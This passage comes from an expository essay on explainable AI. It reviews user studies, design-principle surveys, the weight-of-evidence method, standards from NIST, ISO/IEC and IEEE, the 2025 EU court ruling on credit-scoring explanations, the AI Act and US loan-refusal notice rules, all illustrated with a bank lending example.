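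Interviews are good for discovering needs that researchers hadn't thought of. A designer of a tool for doctors told Liao and colleagues that doctors disliked explanations of how the system had reached its recommendation, because they already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that decision. An experiment comparing two accounts of the model's reasoning would not have revealed this need. But this is the designer's account, and the researchers didn't interview any of the doctors.

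Interviews can't show whether people do better when they get what they asked for. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people making decisions caught fewer mistakes with the explanations they preferred. People can also be wrong about how well they understand an explanation.

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted these problems in a dataset about income and watched 11 data scientists explore it. For example, the researchers changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The charts then showed a spike in predicted income at 38.

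Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong with the ages. One who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. If Kaur and colleagues had asked only for opinions, they might have concluded that the tools worked well.

They also surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not clearly differ in how ready they thought it was for use. Only 18% of all respondents rated the model's readiness as low.

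A user's request in an interview is a hypothesis about what would help. If a bank's loan officers ask for a chart of the model's reasons, the bank could take the request seriously, but it should still check whether the officers catch more errors with the chart.

### 330 principles from 35 papers

*Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to combine such advice. "Human-centred" here means that designers consider how people make decisions and communicate. The researchers searched two databases for papers from before November 2023 and narrowed 592 results to 35. They extracted 246 recommendations and split any that contained more than one idea, which gave them 330 principles. For instance, they split the advice that an explanation should be timely and adapted to the reader's expertise into two.

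They then sorted the principles into 43 codes, or labels for recommendations with similar meanings, and grouped the codes into four areas:

- **What to explain and which methods to use:** 137 principles
- **Characteristics of the finished system:** 88
- **How people think, and the context they work in:** 54
- **The design process:** 51

To check the sorting, a second person assigned one of the 43 codes to each principle without seeing the first person's choices. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

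κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of principles on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.66, which Hughes and colleagues count as "substantial" agreement. With so many codes, chance agreement would be only about 3%, so the two people probably chose the same code for about two thirds of the principles and different codes for the other 110 or so.

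The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to the second coder's inexperience with explanation methods, and others to codes with similar meanings. Both reasons are plausible, but they also suggest that a designer could struggle to tell some of the principles apart.

The 88 principles about the finished system form ten characteristics, which the researchers regard as the core of the field's advice. The examples from the bank are only illustrations:

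| Characteristic | Principles | Example at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptable | 15 | The loan officer can get more detail than the customer |
| Appropriately simple | 13 | The refusal letter avoids technical terms |
| Traceable | 10 | The officer can see which records led to the refusal |
| Interactive | 8 | The customer can enter a different income and see the result |
| Time-sensitive | 8 | The reasons arrive with the decision |
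| Accurate | 8 | The reasons match what the model did |
| Consistent | 7 | Every refusal letter has the same layout |
| Controllable | 7 | The officer can overrule the model |
| Conversational | 7 | The customer can ask a follow-up question |
| Understandable | 5 | A reader who knows nothing about machine learning can follow the letter |

Small differences between these counts mean little because the coders disagreed so often. The counts are also of principles rather than papers, so a characteristic could rank highly because a few papers had long checklists. One paper supplied 42 of the 330 principles and another supplied 28, together more than a fifth of the total.

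### Whether the principles carry over

Hughes and colleagues conclude that their codes reflect general principles that "apply across domains and user types", but they also write that there can be "no one size fits all approach". Both can be true if the codes name topics that every designer should consider and the right design still varies. For instance, every bank and hospital has to decide how simple an explanation should be, but they may reach different answers.

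A list of shared topics is useful, but a weaker result than a trend like the one Lage and colleagues found. A designer who knows that extra lines slow readers down can predict the effect of adding a line, but can't predict anything from "be appropriately simple" until somebody says what is appropriate.

The evidence that the codes are general is also weak. Hughes and colleagues point out that most codes combine advice from several domains, and from papers with both general and specific aims. But 23 of the 35 papers had already described their principles as general. Even if a study of hospital doctors describes its advice as general, someone would still have to try that advice on loan officers to test whether it applies to lending.

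Sorting recommendations into broad codes also makes them look more general than they are. The code for similar and dissimilar cases, for example, includes advice from healthcare and insurance papers. Doctors might need to see a patient who resembles the current one, while fraud investigators might need to see a claim that differs from the one they are reviewing. Both needs would count towards the same code, even though a system designed for the doctors would show the investigators the wrong cases.

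The selection of papers is narrow too. Fifteen of the 35 are about healthcare, and they supplied 155 of the 330 principles. Another 93 came from papers that weren't about any particular domain, so these two groups supplied about three quarters of the principles. Every other field has one or two papers. Apart from the domain-neutral papers, only one field supports "controllable" and only one supports "conversational".

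Some of the agreement may be repetition. Thirteen of the papers drew on literature reviews, so an influential source such as Miller's review could be counted several times. Agreement means more when researchers reach the same conclusion independently. Hughes and colleagues mention one possible case. Gu and colleagues recommended traceable explanations after a study with medical experts, without citing Sokol and Flach, who had recommended them earlier. Even this would mainly show that different people want traceability, not that it improves their decisions.

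The two most common characteristics, adaptable and appropriately simple, are also the ones that most clearly depend on context, so the objection that general rules are too vague applies to them. "Traceable" is more definite, because the bank's system isn't traceable if an officer can't find the records behind a refusal. Characteristics can also conflict, since the advice on accuracy includes being complete, while the advice on simplicity includes avoiding too much detail.

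The researchers' definition of human-centred explainable AI doesn't resolve such conflicts. Under it, explanations should have "one or more" of the ten characteristics, so a bank could meet that condition just by using the same layout for every letter. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that designers need more guidance on which characteristics matter in which setting and how to measure them.

Even fairly specific advice may not suit everyone. Eight principles fall under another code, which is to show how certain the system is. But a designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues called a confidence score of 67% "stupid" and hard to use, because people don't normally put a number on how sure they are. This is one person's opinion, but many of the principles also began as opinions in small studies.

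The review's search stopped in 2023, so it misses three years of research, including most work on explanations written by language models. It also covers only papers that explicitly linked their principles to human-centred explanation, and the search terms didn't include "guidelines" or "interpretable machine learning". The 35 papers don't include the experiment by Lage and colleagues. The review is therefore a good account of what one research community recommends, but it can't show which recommendations work.

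### Principles from psychology

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) has a shorter list, with 14 principles drawn from about 40 years of research, and puts more weight on how people learn. (This is a different team from the one behind the MIB benchmark.) Many of the principles concern the process of explaining more than the wording. People try to make sense of a system for themselves, whatever the designer gives them, so an explanation should help them do that. They usually need one when something surprises them, and may need another when the system changes.

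At the bank, an officer probably doesn't need reasons for every routine approval, but would want them when the model refuses somebody with a high income and no debts. Unlike "be adaptable", this principle predicts when an explanation will have an effect, and some evidence supports it. In a study by Alam of a simulated medical diagnosis system, cited by Mueller and colleagues, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. The same research suggests that local explanations, which give reasons for single decisions, improved users' immediate satisfaction, while global explanations, which cover the whole system, affected how well users finally felt they understood it.

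The paper also includes a scorecard with eight levels of support for self-explanation. The lowest is no explanation at all. Higher levels include showing which inputs mattered and showing cases where the system failed, and the highest is explaining why it failed. The bank could use the scorecard to notice that it gives officers plenty of charts but never shows them a loan the model got wrong. Mueller and colleagues suppose that higher levels generally give users more relevant information, but they don't claim that a higher level will work better in any particular case.

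They are more cautious than Hughes and colleagues about generalizing. They warn that measures, features and formats that have worked in some contexts are "likely to fail in others", and they want developers to test explanations with representative users doing actual work.

By 2023, several members of the team had helped write another list, of 12 principles. It kept the ideas about self-explanation, surprise and repeated explanation, and added that people may not engage with explanations at all, which fits the experiments on overreliance. An earlier principle was that contrasts and counterfactuals help people understand a system. Under the new list, they might help only if the user already knows how the system normally behaves.

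That condition makes the principle easier to test. A bank could give the same counterfactuals to new loan officers and to officers who had used the model for a year, then ask both groups to predict the model's decisions on borderline applications. The experienced officers should benefit more if the principle is right, and if they don't, the condition is wrong, at least for lending.

The psychologists' lists overlap with the ten characteristics, particularly on interaction and on fitting the explanation to the context. This overlap only modestly supports the shared advice, because some of the same people wrote both of the psychologists' lists, and researchers in this field often rely on the same earlier work.

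### Turning a list into an algorithm

Most lists of principles, including the four from the US standards agency NIST, leave developers to work out how to apply them. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built a method from their own list. Drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, they proposed that explanations should be:

- **Contrastive:** they say why the model chose this output and not another.
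- **Exhaustive:** they say why the model rejected every alternative.
- **Modular:** they break the prediction into simple parts.
- **Expressed in quantities that are easy to understand.**
- **Parsimonious:** they include only the most relevant facts.

The second and fifth principles are hard to combine. If a model chooses one disease from 100,000, an explanation that covers every alternative could be enormous.

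The method uses a statistical idea called the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence e supports a hypothesis h:

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The fraction divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it. The weight of a fever in favour of flu is then log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A negative weight would count against flu.

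The weight doesn't say how likely flu is overall. That also depends on the odds before anyone considered the fever:

log(new odds) = log(starting odds) + weight of evidence

If the starting odds of flu are 1 to 9 (a 10% chance), the fever raises them to 2 to 9 (about 18%). If the starting odds are even, the same fever raises the chance from 50% to 67%.

When there are several pieces of evidence, their weights add up. Suppose the bank's model refuses one applicant in four, so the starting odds of refusal are 1 to 3. The evidence for our customer might look like this:

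| Evidence | Frequency among refused applicants compared with approved ones | Weight in favour of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 6 times as common | +1.79 |
| High debts, given the low income | Twice as common | +0.69 |
| No missed payments, given both of the above | Half as common | −0.69 |
| **Total** | **6 times as common** | **+1.79** |

Multiplying the starting odds by six gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of refusal. The customer can see that the clean payment record cancelled out the effect of the debts. The comparison is with applicants the model approved, because the method explains the model's decisions, not whether people repay.

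For models with many possible outputs, the method rules out groups of alternatives in steps. It might first explain why a patient's illness looks viral and not bacterial, then why it looks like flu and not another viral disease. If each step removes about half of the remaining options, narrowing 100,000 diseases to one takes around 17 steps. When a bank can also offer a smaller loan, a customer who asks "Why did you refuse me?" could mean the full amount or the smaller one. One step could explain why they didn't get the full amount, and the next why they didn't get the smaller one.

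The five principles were specific enough to shape an algorithm but not to determine all of it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues list four choices that depend on the application: how to group the outputs, what order to consider the inputs in, how to obtain the probabilities, and what to show the user. The order matters because the weight of the customer's debts already takes income into account. Starting with the debts could change both weights, though not their total.

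The display matters just as much. When there are many pieces of evidence, the paper suggests showing only the strongest, and mentions leaving out weights between −2 and 2 as a rule of thumb. That rule would remove every reason from the bank's table. Two developers could follow the same five principles and give the customer quite different explanations.

The researchers tried the method with ten machine learning practitioners, using a model that sorted news articles into six categories such as "Business" and "Lifestyle". The participants did a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then answered questions about the model's predictions. The whole study took them 1.7 hours on average.

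Seven of the ten struggled with the starting probabilities. Participants spent an average of a third of the tutorial on them, and most still ignored them or used them incorrectly. This is a problem for the principle about easily understood quantities. The method displays the starting odds separately because people tend to neglect them, but many of these practitioners neglected them anyway. They still managed to answer questions where the starting probabilities mattered, perhaps by using other numbers on the screen. Two people gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative input value.

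Step-by-step explanations worked better. Seven of the ten participants used the steps to answer accurately why the model had rejected particular categories. All ten switched between a summary by input group and the details for individual inputs, and the most common request was to make switching easier. This gives some support for interactive explanations, at least among people who build models.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the weight of evidence is better than SHAP or that any of the five principles helped. The participants were specialists who were given a long tutorial, and a bank could hardly require that background and training of everyone it refuses a loan. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues say their principles are not "exhaustive or universal" and that some may be unnecessary in some settings. They could find out which ones are unnecessary by removing one feature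 of the tool at a time, such as the steps or the limit on how much evidence it shows, and testing each version with practitioners and loan applicants.

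## What technical standards and laws require of explanations

Standards and laws are harder for designers to ignore than principles published in a journal, because customers may ask for a standard and breaking a law may lead to fines. Committees, parliaments and courts write these texts for people with conflicting interests, so the texts are evidence of what institutions can agree on. They agree that an explanation should reflect how the system reached its output and that it can leave out much of the detail. Under most of them, the intended reader should also understand the explanation, but none of the texts discussed below sets a test of whether the reader does.

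### NIST's four principles

The US standards agency NIST published its list in 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that any system meant to be explainable should follow these principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or for the process behind them.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand the explanation.
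- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The "explanation" principle requires very little by design, because it imposes no measure of quality. A bank could satisfy it by telling a customer that it refused their loan because of their star sign. If the model did not use star signs, that explanation would violate the accuracy principle.

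Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who reads it, so a loan officer can understand a letter that a customer doesn't. Phillips and colleagues write that "one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist". Their four principles still apply to every explainable system; only the explanations vary. They also mention some features that make explanations easier to understand in general. For instance, people may find it easier to follow why a system did something than why it didn't do something else.

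The accuracy principle is flexible too. Phillips and colleagues allow an explanation to leave out details to suit its audience, as a neuroscience professor does when describing a new finding to a student or a friend instead of a colleague, but they don't say how much it can leave out. If three simple rules match the bank's neural network on 90% of applications, the principle doesn't determine whether the rules are accurate enough to give to an executive.

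The knowledge limits principle concerns when a system should withhold an answer. In NIST's example, someone shows a picture of an apple to a system that identifies birds, and the system could reply that it can't find a bird. This is probably the easiest principle to check, because a tester can show the system pictures of apples. The principle resembles the warning about unusual apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

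Phillips and colleagues at NIST, a measurement institute, present the principles as a roadmap towards measuring explanations. In 2021, researchers were still developing measures of both meaningfulness and accuracy. An auditor could use the principles to decide what to ask a bank, but would need another source for a pass mark.

### A shared vocabulary from ISO, IEC and IEEE

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a longer document, TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, in September 2025. It defines explainability as a property of a system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Several researchers had proposed including the audience in the definition.

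The document covers ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people a system makes decisions about. It then sorts explanation methods by their properties. For our refused customer, a bank might fill in some of the entries like this:

| Property | Entry for the refusal letter |
| --- | --- |
| Expertise of the audience | No technical knowledge |
| Scope of the information | One decision |
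| Form | Text |
| Technical approach | Post-hoc |
| What the method needs from the model | The ability to run it again with altered inputs |

Another bank could use the same entries to describe its own letters, and a regulator could see at once that the two banks were doing the same thing. This is useful because, as ISO/IEC acknowledge, the field's terms are inconsistent. The document describes methods and offers guidance on choosing between them, but its taxonomy does not distinguish good letters from bad ones.

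ISO and IEC also published it as a technical specification, which they use for work that isn't ready to become a full international standard. They hope it will help organisations comply with regulations on explainability, whatever term those regulations use for it. A bank could cite the specification to show that it had considered the right questions, but this wouldn't show that its customers got useful explanations.

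The engineering body IEEE had approved a similar document, a guide called IEEE 2894, in February 2024. According to IEEE SA (2024), IEEE's standards arm, the guide defines explainable AI, matches types of method to the situations they suit, and covers how to evaluate their performance. Organising the advice by application is somewhat like the proposal for industry-specific standards. But IEEE 2894 has no mandatory requirements for developers to meet, because a "guide" in IEEE's terminology only offers options, unlike a "standard".

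### A pass mark still in preparation

IEEE has a more ambitious project, P2976, which would create a standard that a developer's system could fail to meet. IEEE SA's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes mandatory and optional requirements that a method or system must satisfy "to be recognized as explainable". The standard would have one category for partially explainable systems and another for fully or strongly explainable ones.

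The project is well behind schedule. IEEE SA's *Standard for XAI* (2021), the original authorisation, argued that many products were claimed to be explainable but no standard offered a unified way to classify them. It gave expected dates of January 2024 for a draft ready for a vote and July 2024 for the finished text. That July, AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI* (2024) still listed the project as "pre-draft".

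The authorisation for P2976 was due to expire at the end of 2025. That October, an IEEE committee recommended changing it and giving the project until 31 December 2027 (IEEE SA, 2025), and the board approved the modified version on 4 November. This version has a new title and no longer commits the project to a machine-readable format for the requirements. In mid-2026, P2976 was still active, with no published standard.

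Committees can be slow for many reasons, so delay alone doesn't prove that the task is impossible. But IEEE, ISO and IEC have finished only the documents that set no pass mark, as one would expect if terms are easier to agree on than thresholds.

The published scope of P2976 also differs from the ISO/IEC definition because it refers to methods, algorithms, applications and systems, but not to an audience. If the final requirements don't mention one either, a bank's model could be "fully explainable" under IEEE's standard, while under the ISO/IEC definition that would still depend on who could understand it. The working group could avoid this by including the audience in the requirements.

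### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law has gone further than the technical documents, partly because a court had to decide a dispute. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK could not be relied on to pay.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given some social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that suggested very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result. Explaining the disclosed score would therefore not have explained the refusal.

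People in authority then disagreed about what the phrase in the GDPR required:

- The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more, and a federal court agreed in 2019 that the company had broken the law.
- The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, found that the company had already disclosed enough.
- An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check these, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after.

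The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because a person could not easily understand it. The company must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated.

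The Court tied these requirements to people's right to challenge a fully automated decision, which they can't use properly unless they understand the reasons behind the decision. This purpose is more specific than a general requirement that information be "meaningful", and one could test whether an explanation serves it.

As an example, the Court said that a national court could find it enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. If our bank operated in the EU and made its decisions automatically, it could write, "We would have approved the loan if you had earned £45,000, or if your other debts had been £10,000."

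That sentence may not be enough by itself. The Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the sentence leaves out the payment record. A cautious bank would list all the data it used and then give the counterfactuals.

### Who can check the explanation

A person who receives a short explanation can't easily verify it. The Court partly solved this by requiring a company that wants to protect a trade secret to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold information as a trade secret, and Austrian law generally allowed this.

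This is a practical way to handle the conflict between completeness and simplicity. The customer gets a few sentences, and the authority can see the formula and check whether those sentences are true.

Checking whether the explanation is intelligible is harder. The Court did not specify a reading level or what share of customers must understand a letter. National judges will have to decide case by case, and a judge who has spent a week on the file is poorly placed to tell whether someone reading the letter for the first time would understand it.

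The ruling also shows that a single agreed term can mean different things in different languages. The GDPR has equal force in every official EU language, and Court of Justice of the European Union judges compared several versions of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise that the information is useful, the Romanian that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it is important. The English and German words can refer to how easy it is to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and took all of them into account. That was a sensible way to interpret the law, but it means that every government had accepted a text whose requirements differed slightly between languages.

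### Two audiences in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, contains one rule for organisations that use AI systems and another for people affected by them. Both rules concern "high-risk" systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, the supplier must also provide instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". An inspector could check whether the instructions exist and state the system's accuracy correctly, but would have to judge whether they are both concise and complete.

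Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and they must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. This fills a gap in the GDPR, whose right to an explanation in CK's case depended on the decision being automated. If a loan officer reads the model's recommendation and then refuses the loan, the decision may fall outside the GDPR rule but within Article 86.

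Asking about the system's role is also useful. If the officer would have refused our customer anyway and the model only confirmed the decision, a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would give the wrong idea of why the customer didn't get the loan. The benchmarks' faithfulness scores could not detect this, because they measure explanations of models, not of the decisions people make with them.

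Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations that allow people to challenge a decision effectively. This standard would bring Article 86 close to the Court's reading of the GDPR.

The dates are complicated, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026:

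| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13, for credit assessment and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 kept its original date because the amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. Formally, the customer has therefore had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but the bank's supplier has until December 2027 to make the system interpretable.

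The customer's right may also be delayed, because it covers only high-risk systems and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Act also generally won't apply to private companies' high-risk systems that were in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could argue from either provision that it doesn't yet owe anybody an Article 86 explanation, and a court may have to settle this.

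The lawmakers gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the postponement. They had written requirements in general terms and expected technical standards to specify how companies could meet them.

### How US lenders choose their reasons

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The lender must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out vague answers such as "you did not reach our qualifying score". The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that relied on a credit score to disclose the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

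The official commentary on Regulation B explains how a lender using a scoring system can identify the main reasons for an adverse credit decision. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of other applicants, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. The comparison group can be applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

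Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant scores 50:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 12 | 15 | 3 | 24 | 12 |
| Other debts | 8 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Payment record | 25 | 20 | None | 22 | None |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** | **62** | | **72** | |

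If the lender gives two reasons and compares the applicant with people who just passed, the notice will list other debts and length of credit history. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, the notice will list income and other debts. Both notices are truthful, and the commentary allows both methods. A notice with three reasons would list the same factors either way, in a different order, but real scoring systems can have dozens of factors.

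This is another form of the problem of choosing replacement values in deletion tests. Comparing a refused applicant with people who just passed is arguably better, because the applicant needs to reach the threshold, not the average. Regulators could have required this comparison, but they left the choice to lenders.

A neural network has no table of points, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. The comparison group then serves as the method's baseline, and the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for such scores can also apply to the reasons in the notice.

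### Whether applicants can use the reasons

The US rules require the stated reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a main reason even if it would look odd. Compliance is unusually easy to check for a points-based system, because an examiner with access to the system can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the notice.

The lending rules require much less to help applicants understand a decision. The notice must be clear, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also requires a lender to disclose a reason such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

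Whether this is enough depends on what the applicant wants to do. An applicant who has no other debts needs only the two words "other debts" to know that something is wrong and to look for a mistake in their credit file.

A notice that only names the factors behind a refusal is not enough for someone who wants to qualify next time. Suppose the lender in the example takes away one point for every $1,000 of other debts, and the applicant owes $12,000. After reading the notice, the applicant might pay off $5,000 and apply again, only to be refused with 55 points. Reaching 60 would have required paying off $10,000, a figure that a counterfactual explanation would have given. If the notice also lists the length of the applicant's credit history, the applicant can improve that factor only by waiting.

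Although the practice is about fifty years old, few published experiments seem to give people real refusal notices and then test their understanding or track whether they later get credit. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from experiments by Lage and colleagues, in which participants struggled with counterfactual questions even with the complete rules in front of them, which refused applicants don't get to see.

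The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. This is one of the few official limits on the length of an explanation. No experiment on explanations of models has found that readers benefit from a fourth reason but not a fifth, though the limit sounds reasonable. The right number presumably depends on how many of the reasons the applicant can act on.

### A common core, mostly about the explanation

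The texts overlap more than their different origins would suggest:

| Text | Must it reflect the actual decision or system? | Can it leave things out? | Must the reader understand it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's principles | Yes | Yes, depending on the reader | Yes |
| ISO/IEC definition | Implied | Not specified | Yes, for a given audience |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Yes | Yes, it must be concise | Yes |
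| AI Act, Article 13 (instructions) | Yes | Concise but also complete | Yes, for the organisation using the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not stated separately | Yes, main elements only | It must be clear and meaningful |
| US refusal reasons | Yes | Yes, main reasons only | The notice must be clear, but not why a factor counted |

So an explanation that was true, selective and written for its reader would be consistent with all of these texts. Three of the ten characteristics in the review by Hughes and colleagues (accurate, appropriately simple and understandable) are much the same. A company that sells the same lending software in Europe and America could reasonably start from these three qualities.

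The agreement is weaker evidence because the institutions read each other's work, and they could easily have all missed the same important thing. Phillips and colleagues cite the GDPR and the Fair Credit Reporting Act as reasons why people want explanations. The IEEE group had seen a draft of NIST's principles when it started P2976, and ISO and IEC wrote their document partly to help companies comply with regulations.

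This agreement also concerns what an explanation should be like, not what people understand when they read one. The parties in CK's case all applied the same phrase, yet the city council accepted an explanation that the data protection authority had rejected, and the court's expert asked for a formula that the EU judges considered insufficient on its own. None of them had to find out what CK or anyone else had understood.

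Lawmakers could bring the two closer together by requiring a test of understanding, and medicine offers a precedent. Companies that sell medicines in the EU have to consult patients about the leaflet in the box. Under a 2009 European Commission guideline, a leaflet passes testing if 90% of participants can find the requested information and 90% of those can show that they understand it, or 81% overall. The tests are small, and passing one doesn't prove that people will take the medicine correctly.

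A similar rule for lending might require that four out of five refused applicants can name a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender would check their answers by running the model. The 80% threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the 90% threshold for leaflets. But the same leaflet test applies to both eye drops and chemotherapy, because it sets the share of readers who must succeed and lets the company decide what to write.
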